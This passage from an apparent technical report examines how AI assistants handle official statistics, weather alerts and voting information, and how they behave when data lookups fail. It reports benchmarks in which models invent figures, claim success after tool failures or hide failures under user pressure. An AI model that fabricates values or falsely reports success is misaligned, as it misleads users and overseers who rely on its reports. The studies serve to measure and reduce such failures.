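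Evaluation is at an earlier stage. According to NISS's *Empowering Generative AI with Trusted Federal Data*, the US Department of Commerce is working with the National Science Foundation on an open-source tool to measure how accurately models answer questions about federal data. In a test for an unofficial Census server, *RAG Ablation Findings* (brockwebb, 2026) scored answers from 0 to 2 on several aspects. A model with no help scored 1.13 for choosing data and 0.61 for handling geography. With 35 expert rules about Census data, the scores rose to 1.58 and 1.52. This was a developer's own test, but it suggests a server should supply guidance along with the numbers.

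### Errors that remain when the lookup works

The perfect score on PLACES came from ten questions about one dataset. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (Lageweg, Goes and colleagues, 2026) shows how much harder it is to query the data of a national statistics office, which may have thousands of tables. The benchmark tested four models on 607 English and Dutch questions about data from Statistics Netherlands. The models had to write queries in SQL, a standard database language, and choose the right table, measure and codes. In one table, A041906 means schools with fewer than 101 pupils and A041907 means schools with 101 to 201, and either code returns a plausible number of pupils.

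Even when the researchers supplied the right tables, GPT-6 Sol selected all the right data for only 70% of questions, and Llama 4 Maverick did so for 31%. The models did worse when they had to rely on a search for tables. The top five search results included every table needed for 65% of the English questions and 56% of the Dutch ones.

At most 16% of the answers fully matched the expected output, but accuracy was much higher than that. Many queries that returned the right values failed to match because they left out columns repeating details from the question, such as the region and year.

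The models had more trouble with codes for places, periods and categories than with the measure itself. When given the right tables, GPT-6 Sol missed an expected code or category in about 18% of its English queries and a measure in about 8%. On 45 of the English questions, all four models made errors of this kind, so agreement between models is weak evidence that a query is right.

These results don't translate directly into an error rate for ordinary users. Lageweg and colleagues started from randomly generated queries, and some questions required combining several tables. People usually ask simpler questions, but they also word them less precisely.

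PLACES has clear examples of how close a wrong figure can be to the right one:

| Question | Right figure | Similar figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of adults in Kauai County who slept too little, 2018 | 36.9% | 38.1% | Adjusted for age |
| Share of adults in West Lafayette, Indiana, who lacked social support, 2022 | 26.5% | 22.3% | Adjusted for age |
| Share of people in West Lafayette, Indiana, who received food stamps, 2022 | 13.8% | 21.3% | West Lafayette, Ohio |

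The unadjusted rate is the share of a place's actual residents who are affected. The age-adjusted rate estimates what that share would be if the place had a standard mix of ages, which makes it better for comparing a college town with a retirement area. Someone who asks only for "the rate" may not know that there are two, so an assistant has to either ask which one they want or choose one and label it.

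People make these mistakes too. One of the pilot's questions asked which Florida county has the most adults with depression. The answer key gives Bradford County, with 5,110, or Putnam County, with 14,934 after age adjustment. But the key also lists 193,043 adults with asthma in Miami-Dade County, at a rate of 9%, so Miami-Dade has about 2.1 million adults. Even if only 1% of them had depression, that would be more people than in Putnam. The team appears to have looked up the highest rate instead of the highest number, so a model that answered correctly would have been marked wrong.

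Economic questions are often even less precise. "Inflation" could mean a consumer price index or one of several broader measures. Data Stewards' *StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data* warns that when datasets are poorly described, a system may use whichever indicator is easiest to find. Definitions can also differ within one agency. Lageweg and colleagues mention that "green energy" includes biomass in some Dutch tables but not in others. Municipalities also merge, so a town's name can refer to a larger area than it did the year before.

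An assistant can also retrieve the right figures but ignore the margin of error. PLACES figures are survey-based estimates. For smoking in Kings County, New York, in 2022, the 95% confidence interval, a standard range of uncertainty, ran from 10.5% to 13.0%. Another pilot question asked whether Brooks County or Cameron County had a higher rate of diabetes. Cameron's estimate was slightly higher, but the uncertainty was too large to conclude that the rates differed, so an assistant that simply named Cameron would have been unjustified even if it had read both records correctly.

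The risk of error increases when no agency has published the figure and the model has to calculate it. In *Trusting your LLM*, Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026) gave models individual records from a large Census survey and let them run code. The models were 75% to 92% accurate on descriptive tasks, such as estimating how many people belong to a group. These calculations require the model to weight each response correctly. If an agency has already published the figure, an assistant should retrieve it instead of recalculating it.

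Finally, agencies revise their figures, sometimes decades later. The official estimate of a country's economic output in 1973 can still change, unlike a past benefit rate. In the UK trial that Research Live describes, most chatbots got that figure for Britain wrong or refused to answer, mainly because their searches found old web pages. The OECD warns that replaced series can continue to circulate without the footnotes that explain the revision. Querying the agency directly usually solves this by returning the latest version. But someone checking a claim made in 1995 may need the figure as it stood then, so the assistant has to know which version the user wants.

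## Failed, empty and missing feed responses

When an assistant has no flood warning to show for a user's town, it can reliably say there isn't one only if it successfully queried an up-to-date feed that covers the town. Otherwise it doesn't know, and saying there is no warning could falsely reassure the user.

### Four states that look alike

An assistant can have no alert to show for four reasons, and each calls for a different reply.

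| State | What happened | What to tell the user |
|---|---|---|
| Checked, nothing found | A working feed that covers the place returned no current alert | "The National Weather Service had no active alerts for your address at 3.10pm." |
| Checked and failed | The request timed out, or returned an error or unusable data | "I couldn't load the official alerts, so I don't know whether one is active. You can check here." |
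| Not covered | The feed leaves out the place or the hazard | "My source only has US alerts. For Chennai, check India's weather service." |
| Never checked | The assistant made no request, or the result never reached the model | "I haven't checked the official alerts." |

The assistant should tell the user that there is no alert only after a successful check, and even then the town may not be safe. Giving the time of the check helps the user see how old the result is. After a failed check, the assistant should retry if the problem is likely to be temporary. The National Weather Service, for example, returns an error to programs that send too many requests, but the limit typically clears within five seconds. An assistant that hasn't checked should usually do so before it replies. The admission in the table is for assistants that can't check.

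Fadurudeen recommends that assistants distinguish "no alert found" from "alerts not checked". Stormwise, the weather-preparedness system in that study, also marks places outside the US as unsupported instead of giving the model an empty list. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) proposes a similar scheme for business software, which labels each required piece of evidence as resolved, empty match, lookup error or stale. If any piece is unresolved, the agent must name what is missing and either abstain or pass the decision to a person. Whether an empty match counts as a real "no" depends on what the source covers. The scheme has no label for a lookup that never happened, which is a serious gap for a chat assistant that decides whether to call a tool.

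The model receives only what the surrounding software passes to it, so it can't determine on its own whether a feed request failed, came back empty or was never sent. If the software turns a timeout into an empty list, the model gets the same input as when the feed has nothing to report. The software can detect whether it sent a request and what came back, so it should record this and pass it to the model along with any data.

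### Empty responses that don't mean "none"

In a silent failure, a response reports success but contains no usable data, or data never reaches the model and nothing signals an error. Even within a single feed, a null, or missing value, can mean different things. Until May 2025, the National Weather Service's 12-hour forecasts showed a null when the chance of rain was below 20%. In its weather observations, a null can mean that a reading is still waiting for quality checks.

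A feed can also look quiet because warnings aren't reaching it. In August 2026, as deadly storms crossed the Midwest, a communications outage at the National Weather Service significantly delayed tornado, flash flood and severe thunderstorm warnings, except on the service's own radio network (Freedman, *A software glitch prevented weather warnings from going out*, CNN). Another nationwide outage on 5 September lasted more than 90 minutes (Gerard, *NWS suffers another nationwide comms outage during active thunderstorms*, 2026). The office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, said it was "presently unable to disseminate warnings".

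Neither account covers what programs received from the alert interface during the outages, but they quite possibly received a normal-looking empty list. The Weather Service generally announces outages in separate administrative messages, so a program that reads only alerts would miss them. Developers could monitor those messages or, as a rougher test, treat the feed as failed if no new alert has arrived from anywhere in the country for an unusually long time.

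Coverage gaps are easier to find in advance. Google's *Get weather alerts* describes an interface that gives developers official alerts for a latitude and longitude. It lists agencies in about 50 countries, but none in Canada or India. The only Mexican agency listed records earthquakes, so an empty response for Cancún doesn't rule out a hurricane. Google may change the list at any time and documents no response field that shows whether a place is covered, so developers have to check each location and hazard against the current list.

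A query can also come back empty because the service couldn't interpret it. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial data services and found that many still report success when this happens. On one people-search service, a search with the seniority code `vp` returned 28,417 records, but the same search with `vice_president` returned no records and no error.

The team then gave 12 models ordinary tasks that used such services. In 94 runs the model ended up with no results. In 41% of these runs it told the user that nothing existed, and in 12% it invented a figure. In 11 runs it tried another search term but never found any records. Adding the accepted terms to the tool's machine-readable description cut failures in the worst field from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. Li and colleagues are affiliated with the company whose platform they used to reach the services. People-search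 databases are also a poor guide to how often official feeds have this problem.

An alert query can also come back empty because the assistant filtered by the wrong event name or forecast zone. Li and colleagues advise repeating an empty query without the filter. For one address, it's simpler to request every alert for the coordinates and then select the flood alerts with ordinary code.

A good query to one source may still not be enough. *GroundEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, includes questions such as whether anyone wrote a report on a particular incident. An agent that correctly answers "no" passes only if it checked the places where the report should have been. By that standard, an assistant in the US should check both the weather service's feed and the IPAWS feed before telling someone there is no warning or evacuation order.

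### Declared and undeclared errors

A model can still report a failed lookup honestly, and it does so far more often when the tool returns an explicit error. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 questions about fictional internal systems in 16 fields, including banking, flights and medical results. Each question asked for an exact value, such as an account balance, that only the tool could supply. The software forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call the tool, and every call returned one of eight kinds of failure.

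The team counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value that the tool's response couldn't support, or refused with a false excuse such as a lack of permission. The main results cover the 688 questions that asked for something the tool was meant to provide.

| What the tool returned | Did it declare an error? | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | Yes | 0% |
| Timeout | Yes | 0% |
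| A redaction marker in place of the value | No | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters in place of the value | No | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | No | 18.6% |
| A response without the requested field | No | 14.0% |
| An empty result | No | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | No | 3.5% |
| All eight types | | 14.1% |

The 14.1% average depends on the mix of failures, a quarter of which were declared errors. The six undeclared types average 18.8%. The zero rates for declared errors come from 172 answers, so the true rate in this set-up could be as high as about 2%. The model also had instructions to base its answer on the value the tool returned. Without that instruction, 10.2% of answers were dishonest.

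Sethi and colleagues then required the model to write a status line before each answer, either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`, and listed the kinds of response that counted as a failure. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%, or from 97 to 6. Instructions that told the model to verify the response, but gave it no failure status to declare, left the rate higher, at 4.5% and 6.5%. The status line also helped under the standard instructions of three widely used agent frameworks, but not as much. The rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% under CrewAI's instructions and from 12.1% to 5.8% under smolagents'.

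Software can also read the line, so a developer could block any answer that omits it. When the model declared a failure, over 99% of its answers were honest, but nearly half of the answers without the line contained a fabrication.

These results come mainly from one model. A larger model from the same family judged the answers, and one person checked a sample of 30. Every tool response in the benchmark was unusable, so the test can't show how often the line would make a model reject good data.

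Copying Sethi and colleagues' line word for word would be a mistake for alerts. They define an empty result as a failure, which makes sense for a bank balance because every account has one, but an alert feed returns an empty list on most days. An assistant that followed their definition would report a failure whenever there were no active weather alerts, and users would soon ignore those reports. The alert version needs separate values for "none found", "failed", "not covered" and "not checked".

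### When a declared error is not enough

The zeros for declared errors don't hold in every setting. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had already failed, such as a web page timing out or an attachment being missing, and the model could see the record of the failure. The models worked under three sets of instructions, and people scored all 3,600 responses.

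| Result | No special instructions | Told to be transparent | Required to fill in four fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims of success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Invented details | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Useful responses | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

The four fields were status, evidence, limitation and next action. They kept every model's false success rate between 0% and 2%. The transparency instruction was less consistent, cutting Claude Sonnet 5's rate from 34% to 3% but Nemotron Super 3's only from 26.5% to 20.5%.

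Most of the false claims came from requests that put pressure on the model. Among the first three models tested, false success reached 85% when the user demanded a choice between fixed options, and was also common when the user asked the model to hide the failure. It was close to zero with neutral or urgent requests. Few people will ask an assistant to hide a failed alert lookup, but many will ask for a yes or no about a warning, so the assistant needs to be able to reply that it couldn't check.

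Zhu and colleagues changed the wording, the rules and the format together, so their test can't show which of these mattered. They included no tasks in which the tool worked, so the high usefulness scores don't rule out false reports of failure. They also don't report any check by a second rater.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) used a more realistic set-up. Four models carried out multi-step tasks using real files, databases and a local web server, and the researchers introduced a fault into 2,100 runs. In 17.3% of those runs, the model asserted a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The rate was 15.3% even when the operating system clearly refused access to a file.

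Partial data was the most dangerous fault, leading to fabrication in 38.3% of runs. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the model reported total revenue of $32,000 when the answer was $48,750. To separate the effect of the content from the type of fault, the team introduced a fault at the same point in each task and varied only what the tool returned. Partial data led to fabrication in 35.2% of runs, an empty result in 19.8% and an explicit denial in 16.0%.

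In Sethi and colleagues' test, by contrast, responses that were cut short produced dishonest answers only 3.5% of the time, probably because the cut removed the one value the user wanted, which made the gap obvious. In the sales table, the remaining rows still looked like a complete table. A list of alerts is more like the sales table. If a response stops after the first 20 of 40 alerts, the user's tornado warning could be among the missing ones, and nothing in the text would show that any were missing.

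Telling the models never to fabricate didn't help when they received partial data. Their fabrication rate went from 38% to 40% in those cases, but fell from 15% to 6% when the system refused access. With a second, stronger model monitoring the first, the rate for partial data fell only to 32.1%. An answer based on half the rows agrees with the rows the model received, so comparing the two doesn't reveal that the rest are missing. A better safeguard would be for the feed to state how many records it is sending, so that ordinary code can check that they all arrived.

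### The weather-alert replay

The benchmarks used invented records or deliberate faults. Fadurudeen's study, published in November 2026, used real weather alerts and, unlike the benchmarks, included a case in which the model never received a response. The study grew out of an incident in Tucson, Arizona. During a flash flood warning, Fadurudeen compared Stormwise with a version that saw only the season and the current weather. That version answered that there were no active alerts, when the National Weather Service had issued two.

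Fadurudeen recorded alerts and weather for 61 US cities and six foreign ones over four days in October 2026 to find out how common this was. The recordings became 117 cases, each a snapshot of one place at one time. Of these, 69 had an active alert, 32 were in the US with no alert, and 16 were outside the US. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then answered every case under five conditions.

| Condition | Received alerts? | False reassurance, alert cases | Any severity assigned, quiet cases | Moderate or worse, quiet cases |
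|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stormwise's production instructions | Yes | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Neutral instructions | Yes | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 (87.5%) | 1 of 32 |
| Neutral instructions | No | 26 of 69 (37.7%) | 31 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| Neutral instructions, plus an order to disclose the lack of alerts | No | 31 of 69 (44.9%) | 32 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| A plain question about how to prepare | No | 0 of 69 | No severity given | No severity given |

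The two conditions with identical neutral instructions give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in whether the model received the alerts. The alerts ended the false reassurance and also reduced other errors, which this count leaves out. Without the alerts, the model addressed the wrong hazard in 19 cases and played down the alert in 7. It responded properly in only 17 of the 69 cases without them, compared with 65 with them. The zero for the plain question means little because those replies were all clarifying questions.

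Without alerts, the model rated nearly half of the quiet cases moderate or worse. It also underrated many real emergencies, so its answers were of little use for telling emergencies from ordinary days.

The disclosure instruction produced false reassurance in 14 cases where the neutral instructions had not, and prevented it in 9, so it made no clear difference. Fadurudeen counted any reply that disclosed the gap as a disclosure, even if it also reassured the user, so the true rate of false reassurance may be higher than 44.9%.

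Most of the false alarms with alerts and neutral instructions were only "minor", but an assistant that reports a minor concern every day gives people a reason to stop listening. Stormwise's production instructions include a sentence telling the model to say plainly when there are no alerts and not to invent urgency. Adding just that sentence to the neutral instructions cut the false alarms from 28 to 10. Removing it from the production instructions raised them only from 0 to 1, so something else in those instructions must have a similar effect.

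The production version returned no guidance in 3 of the 69 alert cases, which is why its total is 66. Fadurudeen thinks the likely cause was an output length limit that was too low for the most complicated alerts. If so, people facing several hazards at once would be the most likely to get no guidance.

Fadurudeen discovered the tsunami tests in the first dataset only when the model identified one as a test. The production version of Stormwise still didn't check the CAP status field, so it could have shown users a test as a real warning.

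### How the measurements went wrong

Fadurudeen first tried to count false reassurance automatically, with a program that searched replies for set text patterns. Across 342 replies, it caught 4 of the 57 cases that hand labelling later found, and 17 of its 21 detections were wrong. Its results also wrongly suggested that the disclosure instruction cut false reassurance from 21.7% to 5.8%, which could have led a developer to release a fix that didn't work.

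A small pilot had been just as misleading. It found no false reassurance in 16 cases with the disclosure instruction. A result of 0 out of 16 is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%, and the rate in the full study was more than twice that.

The hand labels have problems too. Fadurudeen was the only rater, had built Stormwise, and had entered it in a competition with prize money. Fadurudeen first labelled 6 of the 66 production replies (9.1%) as false reassurance, then reread them and wrote more detailed categories, which reduced the figure to 0%. The study discloses this, and the new categories also moved some replies in the other direction, but the zero figure is hard to trust because Fadurudeen chose the definitions after seeing the results.

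The main finding, that supplying the alerts makes by far the biggest difference, holds even if playing down an alert also counts as false reassurance. By that definition, the rate of false reassurance is 4.5% for the production version and 1.4% for the neutral instructions with alerts. Without alerts, it is 48%, or 49% with the disclosure instruction.

The results apply to one model and one system in one season. The 69 alert cases involved only 59 separate events, and none had the highest severity. The computer recording the alerts was asleep for 77% of the four days, so the study probably missed many short warnings, including those for tornadoes and flash floods, for which false reassurance would be most dangerous.

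### Why a status line might work where a disclosure instruction did not

Sethi and colleagues' status line removed about 94% of dishonest answers, while Fadurudeen's disclosure instruction had no measurable benefit. No study has compared the two directly, so any explanation for the difference is an inference.

The most plausible explanation is that the status line gave the model something to judge. In the tool-failure benchmark, the model could read the response it received and decide whether it contained a usable value. In the weather replay, the model received nothing from the alert feed. Its instructions mentioned that alerts were missing, but its only other evidence was the current weather, which often looked calm. Kaynar and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their honesty instruction helped when the model could see an error but not when data was missing with no sign of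 it.

The format of the answer may also matter. The status line let the model report a failure before it answered. Stormwise required the model to choose a severity from "none" to "extreme", with no "unknown" option, so even a model that disclosed the gap had to guess the severity. Zhu and colleagues' test supports this explanation, because the models were given the same failure under every set of instructions but did much better with the four required fields than with a general request for transparency.

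A researcher could separate these explanations by rerunning the weather cases without alerts. In one version, the model would receive a message that the alert request had failed. In another, it would receive no message but would have to report an alert status, with "not checked" as one of the options. A third version would include both the message and the required status. This would be cheap, since the main study's model calls cost less than $5.

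Developers can have the software send the model an explicit message about the state of the lookup and require the answer to include it. This is easier with an official feed than with a web search. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) points out that a search tool can't detect that it has failed, so the software has to predict when the results are inadequate. With an alert feed, the software can at least detect a timeout, an error code or a place outside the coverage list, and report it to the model in plain words.

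## Ways of giving the user the official record

After a successful lookup, the assistant can show the record word for word, copy its values into a fixed template, paraphrase it with the original alongside, or send the user to the official page. Ordinary software can check more of the reply when the model writes less of it.

| Form | What the model may write | What software can check | What the user must do |
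|---|---|---|---|
| Record word for word | At most a sentence introducing it | That the text matches a current record exactly | Read official wording and work out what applies |
| Filled template | The text connecting the copied values | That each value matches its field, and that the model added no new ones | Read a short message |
| Paraphrase beside the record | The whole explanation | The record itself, and the numbers in the paraphrase, but not its meaning | Compare the two |
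| Redirect | A sentence about where to go | That the link is on an approved list and the page loads | Open the page and find the answer |

Showing the record word for word works well for short fields. Users can understand "Go to the high school on Hill Road", from the county flood warning used earlier, without a model's help, but they need help with a tsunami bulletin that gives gauge times in Greenwich time. Quoting only part of a record can mislead. An assistant that showed only the amount and deadline of the Northmoor heating grant, even if it copied both exactly, would leave out the rule excluding tenants whose rent includes heating. Developers therefore need to decide in advance which fields must appear together.

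A paraphrase beside the record can answer the user's question, and the record lets a careful reader catch mistakes in the paraphrase. But many users will read only the paraphrase, because people who could easily interpret the record wouldn't need one. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes more than 3,000 guides that Washington Post reporters collected from six chatbots. In those guides, advice to use official tools often came below a long and partly wrong answer. An assistant should put the record first. If the paraphrase then fails a check, the software can delete it and leave the record on the screen.

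### Filling a template step by step

At 12.30pm the county flood office extended its warning and told people to evacuate. At 1.00pm a parent asks an assistant whether a primary school inside the new area is affected. A template could work like this:

1. Ordinary code finds the alert in force at the school and reads its fields.
2. The code copies the values into a template that a person wrote in advance. The record stores the expected start of the flood as `2026-05-12T14:00:00-05:00`, so the code also converts it to "2.00pm".
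3. The model receives the question and the filled template, and writes a sentence or two of connecting text.
4. The code searches the connecting text for numbers, times and place names. If it finds one that isn't in the record, it discards the model's text and shows the template alone.

The filled template would read:

> Flood Warning from the county flood office, sent at 12.30pm. Go to the high school on Hill Road. Flooding expected from 2.00pm. This notice expires at 10.00pm unless the office changes it.

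The check in step 4 works well against invented values and badly against almost everything else:

| Connecting text from the model | Result of the check | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| "The school is inside the warning area, so leave now." | Accepted | Yes |
| "The river should reach the school at 2.30pm." | Rejected: 2.30pm isn't in the record | No |
| "Mill Lane Primary is inside the warning area." | Rejected: the record doesn't name the school | Yes |
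| "You have until 10.00pm to leave." | Accepted | No |
| "There is no need to hurry." | Accepted | No |

The sentence about 10.00pm is the most dangerous. That is the real time the notice expires, but a parent who relied on it could still be at the school eight hours after the flooding was due to begin.

Claude made the same kind of mistake in the Post's test. For an address in Wyoming, it listed Curt Meier and Ana Cordova as the candidates for the US Senate. Both were candidates in the state that year, but Meier was running for treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction. Checking only that each name appeared in the state's candidate list would not have caught the mistake.

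A stricter rule would ban numbers, times and places from the connecting text. Times would then appear only in the template, each next to a label that a person wrote. The rule would block "until 10.00pm", and also "until ten tonight" if the software recognises numbers written as words. It would still allow "There is no need to hurry."

For the most serious alerts, developers could also write the connecting sentences in advance and let code choose between them. If the response type is Evacuate and the school is inside the polygon, the code prints "The place you asked about is inside the area. Leave now." The model then writes nothing, so it can't help a parent who also asks how to move a child who uses a wheelchair. The assistant could answer that question separately, below the warning.

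The sentence about Mill Lane Primary shows the opposite problem. It was correct but was rejected because the name came from the parent's question. Accepting any value the user mentions would fix this but also let through users' mistakes, such as the £25,000 Isa allowance in the Which? test. It's safer to accept a place name only after the software has found the place on a map, and never to accept amounts or times from the question.

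### Translation

Translation makes this harder. Nearly 69 million people in the US speak a language other than English at home, according to Yoksoulian (2026). Many of them also read English well, but the exact official wording is of little use to those who don't. A translation replaces every word of the record, and checking the numbers won't show whether the translation has confused a "watch" with a "warning". In the US, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, had standard alerts translated in advance, while the National Weather Service uses AI to translate its own text.

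The FCC's system uses 18 templates, each for a common type of emergency. The sender can add the agency, the location, the time and what people should do (tlp.law, 2025). Under the FCC rules, the phone must display the template in the owner's default language if available, and in English otherwise.

| | FCC templates | Weather service translation |
|---|---|---|
| When the translation happens | Before any emergency | After a forecaster writes the text |
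| What it covers | 18 types of phone alert | Forecasts and warnings |
| Languages besides English | 13, plus American Sign Language | Spanish, Chinese, Vietnamese, Samoan, French and others |
| Main risk | The emergency doesn't fit a template | An error in any sentence |
| Status in December 2026 | Phone companies must support them from 12 June 2028 | In use at participating offices |

The template approach lets experts check every fixed sentence before anyone's safety depends on it, but it is weaker at handling text that the sender fills in. A name like "Hill Road" can stay the same in Vietnamese, but "go to the high school" has to be translated, and the template can do that only if it already offers the phrase as a fixed choice. Templates also cover only a fixed set of languages. The 13 that MeriTalk lists include German and Italian but not Samoan, which the weather service covers.

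The templates have been slow to arrive. The FCC adopted the requirement in October 2023 and the wording in January 2025, according to the Southeast ADA Center's *FCC Announces Compliance Date for ASL and Multilingual Wireless Emergency Alert Templates* (2025). Slator's *Over a Dozen Attorneys General Call on FCC* reports that the agency then delayed formal publication so long that more than a dozen state attorneys general threatened legal action. APCO International's *FCC Advances New Enhancements for Wireless Emergency Alerts* gives the deadline as 2028, and even then each alerting authority will choose whether to send a multilingual alert.

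Officials can use the FCC's emergency alert templates on web pages without waiting for phones to support them, according to the Pacific ADA Center's *FCC emergency alert message templates in 14 spoken languages* (2025). An assistant could use the same wording today, with ordinary code copying in the place and time.

The weather service's translation has been running for longer. According to O'Malley (2025), in *National Weather Service no longer translating products*, the service replaced manual translation with software from the AI company Lilt in late 2023 because it considered the manual work unsustainable. In April 2025 the contract lapsed and the translations stopped. The service reinstated the contract later that month and expected translations to resume by 28 April, Eos (2025) reports. A template stored on a phone would have kept working during such a lapse.

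By 2026, the National Weather Service's AI translation programme let people read translated text from participating offices in real time, and forecasters could choose between dialects. *Introducing the National Weather Service Artificial Intelligence Language Translation Program* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the programme also sends every translation through a second automatic step as part of its quality checks. Congress's audit agency, the GAO, has recommended that the weather service update its plan for the project, and the service's parent agency agreed.

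An assistant's best source is the authority's own translation of the warning. If there isn't one, the assistant could fill in a pre-translated template and keep its own translation of the remaining text separate, labelled as unofficial, with the original below. Translating the whole warning freely would be riskier, because a user who can't read the original has no way to check the result.

### Voting questions before the November 2026 midterms

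Between 2024 and 2026, the largest AI companies moved from redirecting voters to other websites to showing them voting information inside the conversation. In 2024, Anthropic offered US users who asked for voting information a pop-up link to TurboVote, a service from the non-profit Democracy Works. That year, OpenAI had ChatGPT direct people to the Parliament's website when they asked where to vote in the European Parliament election.

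Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes another redirect, this one for the 2026 midterms. When someone asks Claude about registration, polling places, election dates or the ballot, a banner points them to TurboVote. Anthropic also tested whether Claude searched the web when asked about the midterms, and two models did so 92% and 95% of the time. The banner is useful when Claude doesn't search, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

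In the autumn all three companies turned to data from Democracy Works:

| Company | What it announced | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Polling places, deadlines and other official data in AI Mode, AI Overviews and Gemini | Rolling out on 9 September |
| OpenAI | Registration rules, deadlines and voting locations in ChatGPT, with links to official sources | Live by 20 October |
| Anthropic | State-specific voting information in Claude | Announced on 14 October, expected later that month |

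These details come from Richardson's *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (2026), OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) and, for Claude's launch, EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026). All three companies also planned to show live results. Neither Google nor OpenAI specifies whether its assistant shows the voting data unchanged or lets the model reword it. This matters because a reworded deadline can be wrong in all the ways a free-text answer can.

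States United tested ChatGPT and Google in early 2026, before these changes, and found that both sent people elsewhere mainly when they couldn't answer the question themselves. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election site in 88% of its answers about the nearest polling place, but in only 34% of its other answers. For Google's written summaries, the figures were 100% and 50%. Neither product could match a voter's address to a precinct, so both had to send people to the state's lookup tool. They could write their own answer about a registration deadline, and often left out the official site.

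States United scored Google's later lists of links at 0% on this measure because they had no text that could recommend a site. That score is somewhat harsh, since the lists averaged 1.6 links to state government sites, so the right page was often listed, though not marked as such.

The tests from October are less encouraging, although none of them isolates the effect of the new data. In the Post's test, the voter guides left out the congressional district 48% of the time, and 22% of those that named one got it wrong. The Post had published its article by 29 October, nine days after OpenAI announced that its integration was live, so some guides may predate the integration. A voter guide also needs districts and candidates, which go beyond the registration rules and voting locations that OpenAI describes. The errors still illustrate a risk of partial coverage, because a voter who sees official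 data for one question may reasonably trust the answer to the next, even if that answer has no official source.

Bot Mutiny reports that in Dewey Square Group's October test, Claude gave wrong or outdated information on about one voting question in three, Microsoft's Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. Anthropic objected that some safeguards may have been missing because the researchers ran part of the test through its developer interface. The non-profit that commissioned the study replied that it had compared answers from the interface and the website and found them similar. They could both be right, because a safeguard such as a banner can appear below an answer without changing the answer itself. A test that scores only the model's text would then find no difference, even if the banner helped many voters.

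### What a redirect costs

A redirect helps only people who follow it, and evidence from web search suggests that few do. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a Google results page included an AI summary, they clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits and an ordinary search result on 8%. Without a summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

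The 1% figure is a good reason not to rely on a link underneath a composed answer, because most readers will stop at the answer. It is much weaker evidence that users would ignore a redirect that gives no answer, since someone who still needs a registration deadline has more reason to click. The searches that produced summaries also differed from those that didn't, so the summaries may not explain the whole gap between 8% and 15%.

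Suppose 100 voters ask about a rule and half would follow a redirect to the official page. At most 50 would get the right information, and nobody would be misled as long as the page was correct. In the English part of de la Fuente and colleagues' test, 71 of every 100 composed answers were accurate and complete, while 12 were outdated or inaccurate. At those rates, composed answers would inform more voters than the redirect but also mislead more. Showing the official deadline in the conversation could do better on both counts, because all 100 voters would see it without clicking.

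Redirects also send many more people to official election sites on Election Day, when those sites are probably busiest anyway. In a one-week sample before the midterms, about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). On Election Day the share was more than 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Google offers election sites free protection against attacks and surges in genuine traffic, but a site has to sign up before the surge.

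For some requests, the assistant still needs to send the user to an official site. A polling-place lookup requires a home address, which a voter may prefer to give to the state instead of an AI company. Users have to apply for a benefit on the council's own site. The assistant can help by linking to the exact form, listing the documents the user will need and adding a phone number in case the page is down.

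The Hawaii tsunami shows why an assistant may need more than one way to give users the official record. While the state emergency agency's website was down, an assistant could still have shown the warning's status from the federal centre's messages. To show the evacuation maps, it would have needed a saved copy, with the copy's date shown.

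## Which source counts as official, and what if it is wrong

An assistant can copy every value correctly and still mislead the user, either because the record came from the wrong body or because the right body made a mistake. Laws, registers and technical checks can largely prevent the first problem. The second is harder to prevent because none of these can establish whether a record is true.

### How a body becomes official

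Official status usually starts with a law that makes a body responsible for certain messages. The US president's power to send a national alert, for example, comes from the Communications Act of 1934, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Alerts* (2025). An organisation can run the equipment without having authority over the messages. FEMA runs IPAWS, but local officials decide whether to send an evacuation warning through it.

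Software can use the WMO's Register of Alerting Authorities to look up who is responsible for alerts about weather and related hazards. The WMO launched the register in 2010 as a routine reference for emergency managers, the media and other intermediaries (WMO letter, 2018). Each entry gives the country, the organisation, the kinds of message it is authorised to issue, the area it covers and the web addresses where it publishes its messages. An assistant asked about a cyclone near Chennai could therefore find the responsible Indian organisation and read alerts only from the addresses in its entry. The register also gives each authority a unique identifier to include in its CAP messages (Gray, Hartley and colleagues, 2025, *Leveraging the Common Alerting Protocol and Cell Broadcast Technology*).

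A listing shows that a government recognises the body, but is weak evidence that its warnings are good. The WMO sets no policy limits on which authorities a country may designate, according to *Reference record for OID 2.49.0*, and editors chosen by each country maintain the entries.

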